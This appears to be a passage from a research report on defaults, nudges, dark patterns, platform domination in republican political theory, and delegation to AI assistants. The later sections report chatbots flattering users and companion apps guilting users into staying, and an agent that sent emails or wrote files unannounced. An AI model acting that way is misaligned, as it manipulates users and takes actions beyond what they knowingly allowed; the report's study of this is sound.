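A default is one kind of nudge. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 440 results on nudges and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43. That average may be too high, because journals prefer positive results and researchers may not write up nudges that fail. If 20 teams test a useless nudge and only the two that got positive results by chance publish, readers will think it works.

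Statisticians can estimate how many results are missing, but only by making assumptions. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the average effect to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used three other methods and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08.

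Neither result shows that defaults are ineffective. Maier and colleagues grouped defaults with other nudges that change the structure of a decision. The corrected average for that group was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. Szaszi and colleagues named defaults as an exception to their pessimism. When Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies of defaults, they found signs that studies with large effects were missing, and adjusting for these raised the average to 0.80. But they warned that such tests can mislead when results vary as much as these do.

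The corrections also have critics. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published effects are positive, whereas the models that put the average near zero imply that about half of the true effects are negative. The models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies that a great many negative results went unpublished. Those results may exist, but the same data would also appear if most nudges did almost nothing, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired.

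Replication Index recommends looking at the positive effects separately, and estimates their average at 0.37 after its own correction. This is a fair answer to the claim that nudges never work. It is less helpful to a designer with an untested nudge, who doesn't know in advance whether its effect will be positive. The positive effects in any varied set will also average above zero, even if the whole set does not.

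A few odd studies can also distort an average. One experiment in the collection found that cafeteria customers ate more when portions were larger, with an effect of *d* = 3.08. Many customers had cleared their plates and so had eaten exactly the same amount, which inflated *d* because it is calculated by dividing by the variation. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. The research blog Data Colada examined another study, in which telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same appeared to raise the organic share from 25% to 76%. The researchers had not assigned shoppers to the two conditions at random. Removing this paper from a different collection of academic studies cut the average effect of nudging from 8.7 percentage points to 6.4.

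Data Colada argues that averages over studies this different are meaningless, with or without a correction. If a default raises saving by ten points in one firm and lowers it by ten in another, its average effect is zero, even though it changed behaviour in both. A company that wants to know what its own default does will learn more from a good experiment on its own users than from any of these averages.

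### Pension savings after the first year

Most experiments on defaults end soon after the choice. In the United States, many employers enrol new staff in a retirement plan unless they opt out, and some also raise each person's contributions every year by default. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) compared 62,430 people hired in the year after nine firms introduced such policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. They estimated that the policies raised saving by 0.6% of income once they had followed what happened to the money, compared with 2.6% when they used only the first year's data and assumed that 85% of staff would accept the yearly increases.

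Staff without automatic enrolment gradually caught up by raising their own contributions. Only about 40% of those due for a first automatic increase took it. Many people left their jobs before earning the right to keep their employer's contributions, and leavers withdrew 42% of their balances in cash. Nine firms are a small sample, but larger datasets show similar losses of savings.

The employer had a large influence on enrolment but only a modest one on wealth, because a default sets only one step and people keep making decisions afterwards. To control how much its staff saved, the employer would have to notice the withdrawals and be able to offset them.

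### Deceptive design patterns

To opt out of a default, a person has to find the option, understand it and complete the process. A deceptive design pattern, often called a "dark pattern", interferes with one of these steps, steering users into choices they would probably not make if informed and unhindered. Examples include a pre-ticked box for insurance, a countdown timer for a sale that continues after the timer runs out, and a "no" button in pale grey.

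Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, measured how common these patterns were by running a program on about 11,000 shopping sites. The program visited product pages, put goods in the basket and went as far as the checkout, and the researchers sorted the text it collected. According to *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022), they found 1,818 patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the total. The true number was probably higher, because the program read only text and would have missed tricks that relied on colour or layout. But the count includes messages such as "only 3 left", which may be true, and it doesn't measure how many shoppers changed what they bought.

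Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested how interface design affects people's choices in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They offered nearly 2,000 American adults a data-protection plan that would start free and then charge a monthly fee. With a plain choice between accepting and declining, 11.3% accepted. In a mild version, the buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and people had to go through another screen to decline. Acceptance rose to 25.8%. In an aggressive version, people who kept declining had to sit through several screens of information with a timer on each, and 41.9% accepted.

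The price of the plan made no significant difference. The aggressive version left people angry, but the mild one produced no such backlash, so a company could use it without hearing many complaints. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. The survey offered a plan nobody had gone looking for, so the percentages may not apply to a shop where people want the goods. The experiment is strong evidence that the design caused the difference, because each person saw a randomly assigned version.

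Cookie banners ask visitors to a website for permission to track them. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined banners on popular British sites and found that only 11.8% met a minimal reading of European law. In an experiment with 40 people, they also found that moving the "reject all" button from the first page of the banner to a later one raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the design change was minor and users could still refuse. A high consent rate may therefore mostly reflect where a site put the button.

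A chatbot's replies can steer users, much as hidden buttons can in other interfaces. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of behaviour, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and presenting the chatbot as a friend. Other AI models judged the answers from 14 chatbots and flagged 48% of them. The figure depends on those judges and on a broad list of categories, which includes producing harmful content, a fault that does not necessarily involve tricking the user.

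Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring an effect by studying how companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, respond when users say goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as making her feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. In experiments, such replies increased people's activity in the chat after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The evidence is thinner for general assistants. Researchers can count suspicious replies fairly easily, but a count doesn't show whether an assistant's flattery changes what people buy or believe.

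### What Google paid to be the default

Google's spending on defaults gives some idea of what they are worth. The company pays Apple, phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers such as Mozilla to make it the search engine that people get unless they pick another. The US government sued over these contracts in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, found that Google had paid $26.3 billion under them in 2021. Google paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

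About half of all American searches went through places these contracts covered. Google had estimated that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple's mobile devices if it lost the default there. Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. The contracts had helped keep rivals from reaching enough users to improve their products and compete.

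An invented example shows how a payment to be the default search engine reflects the default's effect on users. Suppose that each phone user brings a search engine $10 a year, and that 95 of every 100 users search with Google when it is the default, but 45 do when a rival is. The default is then worth up to 50 × $10 = $500 a year to Google for every 100 users, plus whatever Google gains from keeping the rival small. The real payments are a rougher guide to the default's effect, because Google paid a share of its revenue from searches made through the default, including those by people who would have chosen Google anyway.

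The $500 comes from 50 people who use whichever search engine is the default. The sum would be the same whether they slightly prefer Google, slightly prefer the rival or don't know that the setting exists. The payments also don't show that the other 45 are wrong to like Google, which Mehta found had the best search engine in the industry. He also noted that Bing handled about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. That may reflect the power of the default, but people who strongly prefer Google may also be the first to abandon Edge.

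*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, reports a field experiment on why people use Google. When the researchers required Google users to choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point, so few people had been staying with Google merely to avoid switching. But when the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back. Of those who accepted money to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. It seems that many people did prefer Google, but partly because they had not tried anything else.

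In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement, partly because a ban would have hurt the companies that rely on the payments. In December he limited default contracts to one year so that rivals could bid for them more often. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government, which had asked for stronger remedies, cross-appealed in February.

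The sums Google pays to be the default search engine on iPhones are good evidence that defaults influence where people search. Who has power over those people also depends on who can change the default. Apple could send millions of searches elsewhere with an update, and Google pays so much because it can't make that decision itself. Users can change the setting too, which limits Apple's power over those who know about it and care.

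Showing that defaults harm users takes more than showing that they change behaviour. Mehta found harm to competition, including that Google could raise the price of text advertisements without fear of losing business, but this doesn't establish that a particular person got worse search results. To have been harmed, she would have to be worse off than under some realistic alternative, by a standard such as her own informed judgement. A large effect on behaviour isn't enough to show that. The opt-in rule in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment also had a large effect, and people disagree about whether it wronged anyone.

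### What the law forbids

Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission may issue guidelines on three practices listed in the article: giving some choices more prominence than others, asking users again after they have decided, and making a service harder to leave than to join. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it gave blue ticks to people who had simply paid, which suggested that it had verified their identity.

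The ban does not apply to practices that EU consumer law or data-protection law already covers, so a misleading cookie banner will usually fall under those laws instead. It also exempts small companies and services that don't spread content to the public, which may include a chatbot that talks to one person at a time. The article sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum difference in consent rates between two versions of a button. The designer of the video app can still choose the order of the menu, the default feed and the colour of the buttons, as long as the result doesn't deceive people or materially impair their choice.

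American law has no general equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, its paid membership. It alleged that Amazon had enrolled people without their consent, and that customers could join in one or two clicks but needed six clicks across four pages to cancel. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

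The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which covers subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. A seller must clearly disclose the important terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging her, and give her a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the disclosure rule. About a week later Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It must also give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

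The act does not change the most important default, which is that a Prime member who does nothing is renewed and charged. Amazon may also keep advertising Prime to people who have declined it. The law regulates how people sign up and cancel, on the assumption that someone who knew the terms and could easily cancel has chosen to stay. The evidence on pensions and search engines suggests that some people who stay have not thought about it.

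European law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, but companies can still choose which feed new users see first. Facebook and Instagram offered such a feed but switched people back to the profiled one when they reopened the app. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta, which owns both, to let Dutch users keep the feed they had picked.

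## When does a company's power over its users become domination?

When the Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep the feed they had picked, people who were happy with the profiled feed would have seen no change on their screens. On the neorepublican view, they still gained some freedom. Until then Meta could override their choice of feed whenever it liked, and now it would have to defy a court to do so.

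### Pettit's three conditions

Pettit gave three conditions for domination in *Freedom as Antipower* (1996; published in Portuguese as *Liberdade como antipoder*, 2010). One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, "with impunity and at will", in some of the choices the other can make.

He used "interference" to mean a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. It can remove an option, make an option less attractive or change what follows from choosing it. A company interferes with a baker who posts videos if it hides the videos out of spite or threatens to hide them unless she buys advertising. Deceit and control of the agenda also count as interference. Accidents and rewards don't, so a company that pays bakers to post on Sundays isn't interfering with them.

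Whether an act makes things worse depends on what people could normally expect. Pettit's example is a pharmacist who, for no good reason, refuses to sell a medicine that a patient urgently needs, or will sell it only at an extortionate price. Interference need not be wrong. A man who deliberately occupies the only telephone box to stop a woman from making a call interferes with her even if he has every right to be there.

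A company's capacity to interfere with its users counts as domination only if the company could use it now. Pettit illustrates this with an old joke about a man who, when asked if he plays the piano, says he doesn't know because he has never tried. A company that would need a year to build software for singling out its critics doesn't yet dominate them that way.

This makes domination narrower than "power over". Suppose the company changes its ranking to please advertisers, and the baker loses half her viewers as a side effect. The company has used its power over her, but it may not have interfered with her in Pettit's sense, since nobody was trying to make her worse off. It may still dominate her, because it could cut her audience on purpose.

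A company interferes with impunity if it faces no consequences for doing so, because the user can't defend herself, nobody will punish the company and it doesn't have to justify itself to anyone. It interferes at will if it can act on a whim, without needing grounds that entitle it to act. A company that may close accounts only when users break a published rule can't act at will. But if nobody checks whether they broke the rule, the company can act with impunity, and the restriction does little to protect users.

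Few people apart from some slaveholders and despots have ever held such power in full. Pettit's more ordinary cases include an employer who can dismiss staff on a whim with hardly any consequences. In *Republicanism* (1997), he changed the wording to interference "on an arbitrary basis". Power is arbitrary in this sense when no institution forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects.

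Domination also varies in how much of a person's life it covers. The company may dominate a casual viewer only in her choice of evening entertainment, but the baker in how she earns her living. Domination does not depend on how the relationship began. Republican thinkers have traditionally rejected contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. For the same reason, a user who agreed to terms that let the company close her account at any time is no less exposed to its power.

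### The kind master

Many modern thinkers have understood freedom as non-interference, an idea that Pettit traces to Hobbes. On this view, a person is free to the extent that nobody obstructs, threatens or manipulates her. This seems to imply that an enslaved woman is free as long as her owner lets her do as she pleases. It also seems to imply that every coercive law takes away some freedom, as Jeremy Bentham thought, even if it protects people from something worse.

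Pettit rejects both conclusions. The owner dominates the woman because she does everything with his permission, spoken or not. She may have avoided interference through luck, cunning or charm, any of which could fail. But a judge can imprison a thief without dominating him, provided the law sets the conditions and a higher court can correct abuses. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes a more everyday example from Pettit, in which an alcoholic thanks a friend for locking the drinks cupboard.

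The owner dominates her somewhat less if he recognises a code of honour and accepts that others may hold him to it, because he then can't interfere with complete impunity. A pleasant temperament alone doesn't reduce his domination. A company's public promise never to sell its users' messages similarly reduces domination only to the extent that breaking it would harm the company, and the company can usually withdraw the promise.

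People who depend on someone's goodwill tend to cultivate it. Mary Wollstonecraft complained in the eighteenth century that dependence on their husbands made women cunning and petty. Hamilton sees similar behaviour online, as when a man buys an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise, or a teenager changes how she behaves to climb Snapchat's ranking of friends. These are weak examples, because people also adapt to things that don't dominate them, such as the weather. A better example would be a baker who stops criticising the company for fear that it will show her videos to fewer people.

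### Two platforms with the same feed

Two hypothetical video platforms, Alder and Birch, rank clips by the same benevolent rule, which favours clips that viewers say, a day later, they were glad to have watched. In five years, neither company has changed the rule or hidden a clip out of malice, and a baker with an account on both has reached the same number of people through each.

Alder's founder can change the rule tonight, for everyone or just for her. Birch can change it only with sixty days' notice and the approval of a council that its users elect. Any Birch user can also complain to an independent tribunal, which can reverse the company's decisions and fine it.

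| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with the baker in five years | None | None |
| What the company needs in order to bury her clips | A message from the founder to an engineer | A published rule that she has broken |
| What burying them out of spite would cost | Perhaps one user | A reversal and a fine |
| What she can do about a new ranking rule | Complain or leave | Vote for the council, then contest the result |

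If freedom is the absence of actual interference, she has been equally free on both platforms. But on Pettit's account, Alder has dominated her throughout, and Birch has dominated her much less. She has reason to be grateful to Alder's founder for her audience, but no such reason to be grateful to anyone on Birch.

This verdict assumes that Birch's rules have force. If the company could dissolve the council or ignore the fines, Birch's users would be as dominated as Alder's. Less domination doesn't guarantee a better feed. Birch's council might approve a dull ranking, and someone who cared only about what she watched could reasonably prefer Alder. A majority of Birch's users might also vote to bury baking videos. Pettit accepts that majorities can dominate people, and he favours some protections that no majority can remove.

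### Is it only the probability of interference?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, deny that their view commits them to calling the kind master's slave free. They look at combinations of actions, so if she can go to market only after flattering her owner, she is not free to go to market without flattering him. They also consider how likely interference is, and arbitrary power generally makes it more likely. If Alder's founder has a 1% chance each year of turning against the baker, the chance that he does so within thirty years is about 26%. In their view, risks of this kind explain the fear and insecurity that worry republicans.

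Suppose Alder's founder is so even-tempered that the yearly chance is only 0.1%, and Birch's tribunal makes enough mistakes that the chance there is also 0.1%. If nothing else differs, Carter and Kramer would call the baker equally free on both platforms. Pettit would not, because on Alder the low chance depends on one man's temperament.

Republicans reply that freedom requires others to be unable to interfere, however unlikely they are to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, which Carter co-wrote, illustrates this with a kind husband in a society that lets husbands frustrate their wives' choices. His power affects how other people treat her, such as whether they offer her a job. Similarly, a bank might hesitate to lend to a baker whose business depends on Alder's founder. But a bank that knew the risk was 0.1% on both platforms might not care which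 one she used.

Requiring that nobody be able to interfere with a person is also too demanding, since any passer-by could stab a pedestrian. Republicans therefore require only that nobody can interfere with impunity. Their critics ask what "with impunity" means if police catch 70% of attackers, and point out that victims still suffer even if police catch them all.

The political theorists Ingham and Lovett proposed a different test in 2019, under which we can ignore someone's possible ill will if proof that he has none wouldn't significantly change how anyone acts. Proof that Alder's founder would never touch the ranking might get the baker a loan, so the test doesn't let us ignore his power over her. Critics answer that the test is in effect a low-probability threshold. They also describe a husband who could lock up his wife, who is too ill to want to go out. They argue that republicans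 ought to say he dominates her, even though proof that he would never lock her up wouldn't change anyone's behaviour.

In *Freedom and Actual Interference*, Goldwater (2020) defends non-interference without relying on probability. A prison wall interferes with a prisoner even when he sits still, because it limits what he can do. A law likewise interferes with people who never think of breaking it. Goldwater argues that slavery interferes with every slave in the same way, however kind the owner. The argument works well for slavery but less well for Alder. A ban on links to rival platforms would restrict even users who never post a link, but the founder's unused ability to change the ranking doesn't yet remove any of the baker's choices.

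The dispute is unresolved, according to the encyclopedia. The two views will lead to the same judgment about most real companies, since firms change owners and strategies, and it is easier to find out whether a tribunal exists than to predict how an executive will behave in ten years. The views lead to different judgments when good character is as reliable as good rules. Someone who still objects to Alder in that case objects to depending on the founder's goodwill, even if she never loses a viewer because of it.

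### Who does the dominating?

Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, but that agent can be a corporation. Maas's doctoral thesis, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), extends the analysis of domination beyond social media to AI in fields such as healthcare and public administration. Maas argues that the people who develop and deploy a system, whom he calls "shapers", dominate those it affects. The shapers make the important decisions, the systems are often too opaque for anyone to hold them to account, and wider social structures make it hard for others to challenge them. For example, if a hospital bought a program to order its waiting list, patients might have no way to question their place on it.

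Other writers have considered people as citizens. The political theorist Uğur Aytac argues that social media companies can arbitrarily interfere with democratic debate because they partly dictate the terms on which people take part. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar asks what could give the companies that mediate people's relations the authority to govern them, since good results alone are not enough.

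Hamilton also worries about companies' influence on politics. He grants that recent research has eased some fears about feeds radicalising people, but argues that the potential to influence them is enough for domination. This holds only if a company could change people's politics by adjusting their feeds, whether or not it does so. Studies of how feeds affect people are therefore evidence about domination as well as interference.

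The algorithm is a less plausible candidate. Hamilton often writes of algorithms as dominating people, but he reports a contrary argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who say that algorithms have no will and so can't dominate anyone. They even think that automated government could reduce domination, since a program that applies a rule has no moods and leaves officials less discretion. But they warn that a bank's lending program may simply carry out the will of its creators, and that customers need some way to challenge it. The bank would then be the dominating party. (A machine with aims of its own would raise a different question.)

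The third candidate is a structure in which no single party holds the power. Nineteenth-century labour republicans pointed out that a worker without land or tools could turn down any particular boss but had to work for someone. The baker may be in a similar position if she can leave any one platform but needs some platform to reach customers, and they all offer the same terms. Market forces could also constrain the platforms. A platform that dropped betting advertisements might lose so much revenue that a less scrupulous rival drove it out of business.

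According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gädeke holds that one person's power over another is domination only against a background of beliefs and practices that authorise it, and that this background dominates even people who have avoided any particular dominator. Neorepublicans usually reply that structures make domination possible but don't themselves dominate, because domination requires someone in a position to interfere.

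The encyclopedia's own example is warehouse workers whose "algo-bosses" set their workloads and cut their hours. If the employer can rewrite the program, the employer dominates the workers through it. If competition would ruin any employer who eased the pace, replacing this one wouldn't help much, and the workers have a complaint that listing who dominates them wouldn't capture. This report uses "domination" only where an agent dominates and "structural domination" for cases where competition sets the pace, because a tribunal can restrain a company but can't remove the competitive pressure on it.

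### Can users simply leave?

Hamilton argues that a company can dominate people even if they can delete its app, for two reasons. First, leaving can be very difficult, since avoiding Google's data collection would mean disconnecting from the internet almost entirely. Second, people who leave still live under politicians and laws that the platforms have influenced. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because newspapers and television also influence voters, as Hamilton concedes, and influencing an election is different from having power over a particular person's choices.

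How hard it is to leave matters more. *Re[Public]an Reasons* (2015), a dissertation on legitimacy, argues that a party dominates others only if it can both interfere with them and make refusing to cooperate worse for them than cooperating, across a wide range of demands. By this standard, a viewer who could switch to an equally good app in five minutes is barely dominated. The baker, who would lose 40,000 followers by leaving, is in a much weaker position.

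Exit can restrain a company even if most people stay, since Alder will hesitate to mistreat its users if many would leave in response. Pettit lists competition among the forces that can reduce domination, and later argues that republicans can support markets while limiting property, exchange and regulation (Pettit 2006). But exit protects users in general better than it protects any one of them. If Alder earns $10 a year from each user and the baker leaves because it buried her clips, it loses $10 a year. It loses more only if other users find out why she left and care enough to follow her.

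### Some unchecked power is unavoidable

The political theorist Keith Dowding pointed out that whenever someone wants to do something, some group could stop her if its members acted together. If that possibility counted as domination, everyone would be dominated all the time, and it would make little sense to complain of it. Philosophers, including Lazar and Gädeke, discuss this as the problem of "cheap domination".

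Neorepublicans answer that the group has to be able to act together. A class of students could drive out their professor, but no student can count on the others to join in. But when a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, the diners and staff can count on one another to help throw him out. Lovett calls them a "latent team". An influencer's followers may be another, if they have learned to attack anyone he names. The baker has more to fear from them than from a million strangers who could do the same. Critics think this answer still counts too many groups as having dominating power.

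The problem is less serious for companies, because a company is already organised to act. But any check on it gives somebody else power, such as the members of Birch's tribunal. Pettit denies that this merely transfers domination to someone else. If two people can each punish the other for interfering, neither can interfere with impunity. And a tribunal that can act only on a complaint, under published rules and subject to appeal, can restrain a company without being free to interfere with it at will. Pettit accepts that there may be a limit, since a police force strong enough to prevent every assault might be more threatening than the criminals. It is unrealistic to expect a platform without any unchecked power, but people can still ask how much there is, over which choices, and whether some practical arrangement would leave less.

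### What each remedy changes

Pettit describes three strategies against domination: protecting the weak, regulating the strong and giving the weak resources of their own. Proposals for platforms use all three strategies, which affect different parts of the relationship between a company and its users.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What people know about the rules and how the company applies them | The company's freedom to change them |
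| Exit and interoperability | The cost of leaving | The company's power over someone who leaves alone |
| Contestation | Whether the company must justify a decision and can lose the argument | The company's right to write the rules |
| Public or user control | Who can change the rules | The power of a majority or a government |

Hamilton wants platforms to explain their recommendations and make them easier to override. An explanation can expose hidden manipulation, which Pettit treats as the main kind of domination that victims may not know about. But if Alder told the baker that it had buried her clips because she criticised the founder, she would be no better able to stop the company from doing so. Maas argues that making a system more explainable isn't enough to prevent domination, and neither is naive, voluntary consultation with the people it affects.

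Hamilton also counts some settings as a form of counter-power, including "Not Interested" buttons and the iPhone feature that lets people ask an app not to track them. Apple's feature is a better check on a video company than the company's own button, because the company can remove the button but not the feature. However, the feature also leaves users dependent on Apple.

Interoperability lets people on different services reach one another, as customers of different phone companies can. If the baker's followers could watch her clips from another app, she could leave Alder without losing them, and she would have less reason to fear its threats. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller rivals that request it, but it doesn't require this of video feeds.

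Letting users contest a company's decisions deals most directly with its impunity. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or demotes a user's post for breaking its rules generally has to give reasons and consider her complaint. She can then go to an outside body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform, or to court. This protects her against some individual decisions, but it gives her no general right to challenge a new ranking that pushes down every baking video. Facebook also set up a board, which some people called its "Supreme Court", to help decide what speech to allow. Such a board reduces domination only to the extent that the company can't ignore or abolish it.

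Users or public authorities would need a say in the rules to influence the ranking itself. Hamilton favours institutions above the nation state, since a company that operates everywhere can escape any one country's control. He treats the forced sale of TikTok in the United States as a check on the company's power, because the sale makes the algorithm's influence subject to American legislators. But a new owner could act as freely as the old one unless those legislators, or the users, can contest what it does.

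Governments can also abuse their influence over a company's rules. Hamilton describes how Elon Musk, the owner of X, complied with demands from Turkey's political leaders to censor some content before an important election. The Turkish users whose posts disappeared gained no power over the decision. Public control would reduce domination only if those users could challenge government officials as well as the company.

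## Does handing tasks to a machine reduce a person's agency?

People deliberately hand over choices when they ask an AI assistant to plan a holiday, answer an email or write a program, whereas a video platform selects what its users see whether or not they ask it to. Whether delegating in this way leaves people with less agency depends on what they hand over and what they can still do afterwards.

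### The control paradox

People often adopt a technology to gain control over a task, and then fear that it will take control away from them. Di Nucci (2020) named this pattern in *The Control Paradox*. For example, a driver might buy a self-steering car because it keeps to its lane better than she does, and then feel uneasy when she isn't steering. Di Nucci discusses drones, video refereeing, smartphones and medical AI. He also applies the idea to politics, where voters delegate power to representatives to improve government and then feel neglected. He suggests that this lack of direct control may help explain populism.

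The driver's hope and fear can both be justified, because they concern different goals. She can gain control over a larger goal by giving up control over smaller ones, as the shepherd does when she leaves individual sheep to her dog. But the driver may not realize she cares how the car swerves until a deer runs into the road.

Delegation means handing over a task or decision while keeping some claim on the result. In some formal models, the person who delegates keeps no such claim. *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (2014), a paper on logics of agency, describes a system in which exactly one agent controls each statement, meaning that it can make the statement true or false. If a traveller controls "the flight is on Friday" and transfers her control to an assistant, only the assistant can then decide whether the flight is on Friday, and she regains control only if the assistant returns it. Most people who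 ask an assistant to pick a day expect to be able to overrule it.

Di Nucci treats delegating control, ceding it and losing it as separate topics, and the definition of control used here suggests how to tell them apart. The traveller who delegates the steps to the assistant keeps control if she can tell whether the trip meets her goal and can change it if it doesn't. She cedes control if she knowingly gives up that ability, for instance by telling the assistant to buy a non-refundable ticket without asking her. She has lost control if she expects to be able to change the booking but can't, perhaps because the ticket is in an account she can't open.

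### Two trips

Suppose the traveller has to be in Lisbon by six on Friday evening for a friend's wedding. She can spend $700 and won't fly overnight. Her assistant compares 200 routes and proposes one that costs $640 and lands at two in the afternoon. She takes a minute to check the price and times, then approves it. On Thursday the airline cancels the flight, and the assistant finds another that lands at five. She hasn't chosen the airline, the route or the seat, but she has controlled whether she gets to the wedding on time and within her limits, probably better than if she had spent an evening searching.

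Her control depends on checking the right thing. If the assistant had reported only "booking successful", she could have approved the trip without learning that it landed on Saturday. Asking her to approve everything might not help either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many approval requests may start to grant them without checking properly.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at work. An operator let AI agents write code and do much of the technical review, but she decided which changes went into the live product and which lessons the agents kept for later. She also denied them access to the product's data. She didn't have to follow every coding decision, but she had to know what each reviewing agent had checked and what she could conclude from its verdict. If a reviewer had checked only whether the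 program ran, for example, its approval was not evidence that the program was secure.

The following spring, the traveller tells her assistant that she is tired and needs a break. It suggests a week at a resort in Crete, she says yes, and it books everything without mistakes. This time she has no goal to check the trip against, only the assistant's description of the resort.

A woman who accepts an assistant's suggestion of a trip to Crete keeps control, since she could have asked for a different trip and got it. Friends and guidebooks suggest trips too. But her autonomy depends on whether she is going for her own reasons. One test is whether she would still want to go if she saw the other trips the assistant had considered, or learned that the resort pays the assistant's maker a commission. If she would have preferred to walk in the Scottish hills, the assistant has efficiently achieved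 an aim that wasn't quite hers. The risk grows if she asks every year, because she may stop thinking beforehand about where she wants to go.

People can also get the right result without understanding how it came about. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students who used a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw were surprised when it wrote files or sent emails without warning. The study compares them to pilots whom Sarter and Woods found confused by cockpit automation that did something correct but unexpected. It also cites research by Adam and colleagues, who found that people feel more in control when they start the delegation than when the system does. (Such a feeling can be mistaken, as the experiments on the sense of agency show.)

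### What delegation can change

Delegation can affect the outcomes a person achieves, the decisions she makes herself, the skills she keeps and the aims she pursues. A gain in one can come with a loss in another, as a few invented cases show.

| Case | Outcomes | Her own decisions | Her skill | Her aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant books the trip to the wedding | Better | Fewer | Less practice at finding flights | Her own |
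| An assistant suggests Crete and books it | Good, if she likes resorts | Only whether to accept | Less practice at planning | In doubt |
| A student hands in an assistant's answer | A higher mark | Fewer | No improvement | Her own, if she only wanted the mark |
| A woman who can't use her hands dictates to an assistant | Better | More | Little change | Her own |

Research on interfaces has covered some of these effects much more than others. Of the 161 HCI papers that Bennett and colleagues reviewed, 122 discussed agency or autonomy in terms of carrying out actions and 99 in terms of making decisions. Only 41 discussed whether results fit a person's values and goals. The fewest, 24, discussed how technology shapes those values and goals, which is the question raised by the trip to Crete. Many papers discussed more than one of these topics.

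Delegating a task may reduce a person's agency even if she still makes the decisions. Several papers in the review suggested that people who decide without taking part in the action have less agency, and that people in supported living keep more of their sense of self when they do things for themselves. In one study of a game where one player gave orders and another carried them out, the researchers said that control had passed to the player who decided, but that the other player's agency had increased because she could visibly affect the game. The woman who dictates, however, gives up only actions that she couldn't perform anyway.

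Zhang and colleagues reviewed 134 papers on people who create things together with AI, and sorted the means of control by stage into input, action, output and feedback. The traveller might be able to state a budget, pause the search, edit the itinerary and complain afterwards about a noisy hotel, all without having thought about where she wanted to go. The review also places AI systems on a range from passive tools to cooperative partners. The more initiative an assistant takes, the more its user needs to notice which aims began as its suggestions.

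Loss of skill often takes longer to appear than the other effects. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. For example, a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants with GPS.

This is a sensible test, but it assumes that the replacement keeps working. If the GPS fails in mid-ocean, the sailor will need her old skill. Some skills also matter because people use them to check the machine. Someone who can no longer read a contract can't tell whether an assistant has summarised it correctly, so she loses some control over the result as well as the ability to do the work. To measure the loss of skill, researchers would have to test people without the assistant, before and after a period of using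 it, because better work with the assistant doesn't show whether people have kept the skill.

### How much do people mind giving up the decision?

In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (2025), Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen tested how people weigh making the final decision themselves against getting better results. They asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income with the help of either an algorithm or a human expert. Each option promised a profit of 3% or 21%, and either gave advice, which left the final decision to the investor, or invested the money automatically. People rated their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

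The average preference rose from 2.57 to 4.97 when the algorithm's promised profit rose from 3% to 21%, but only from 3.49 to 3.99 when the algorithm left people the final say. In a second experiment, 210 people received £1 to invest, and having the final say made no significant difference to their preference.

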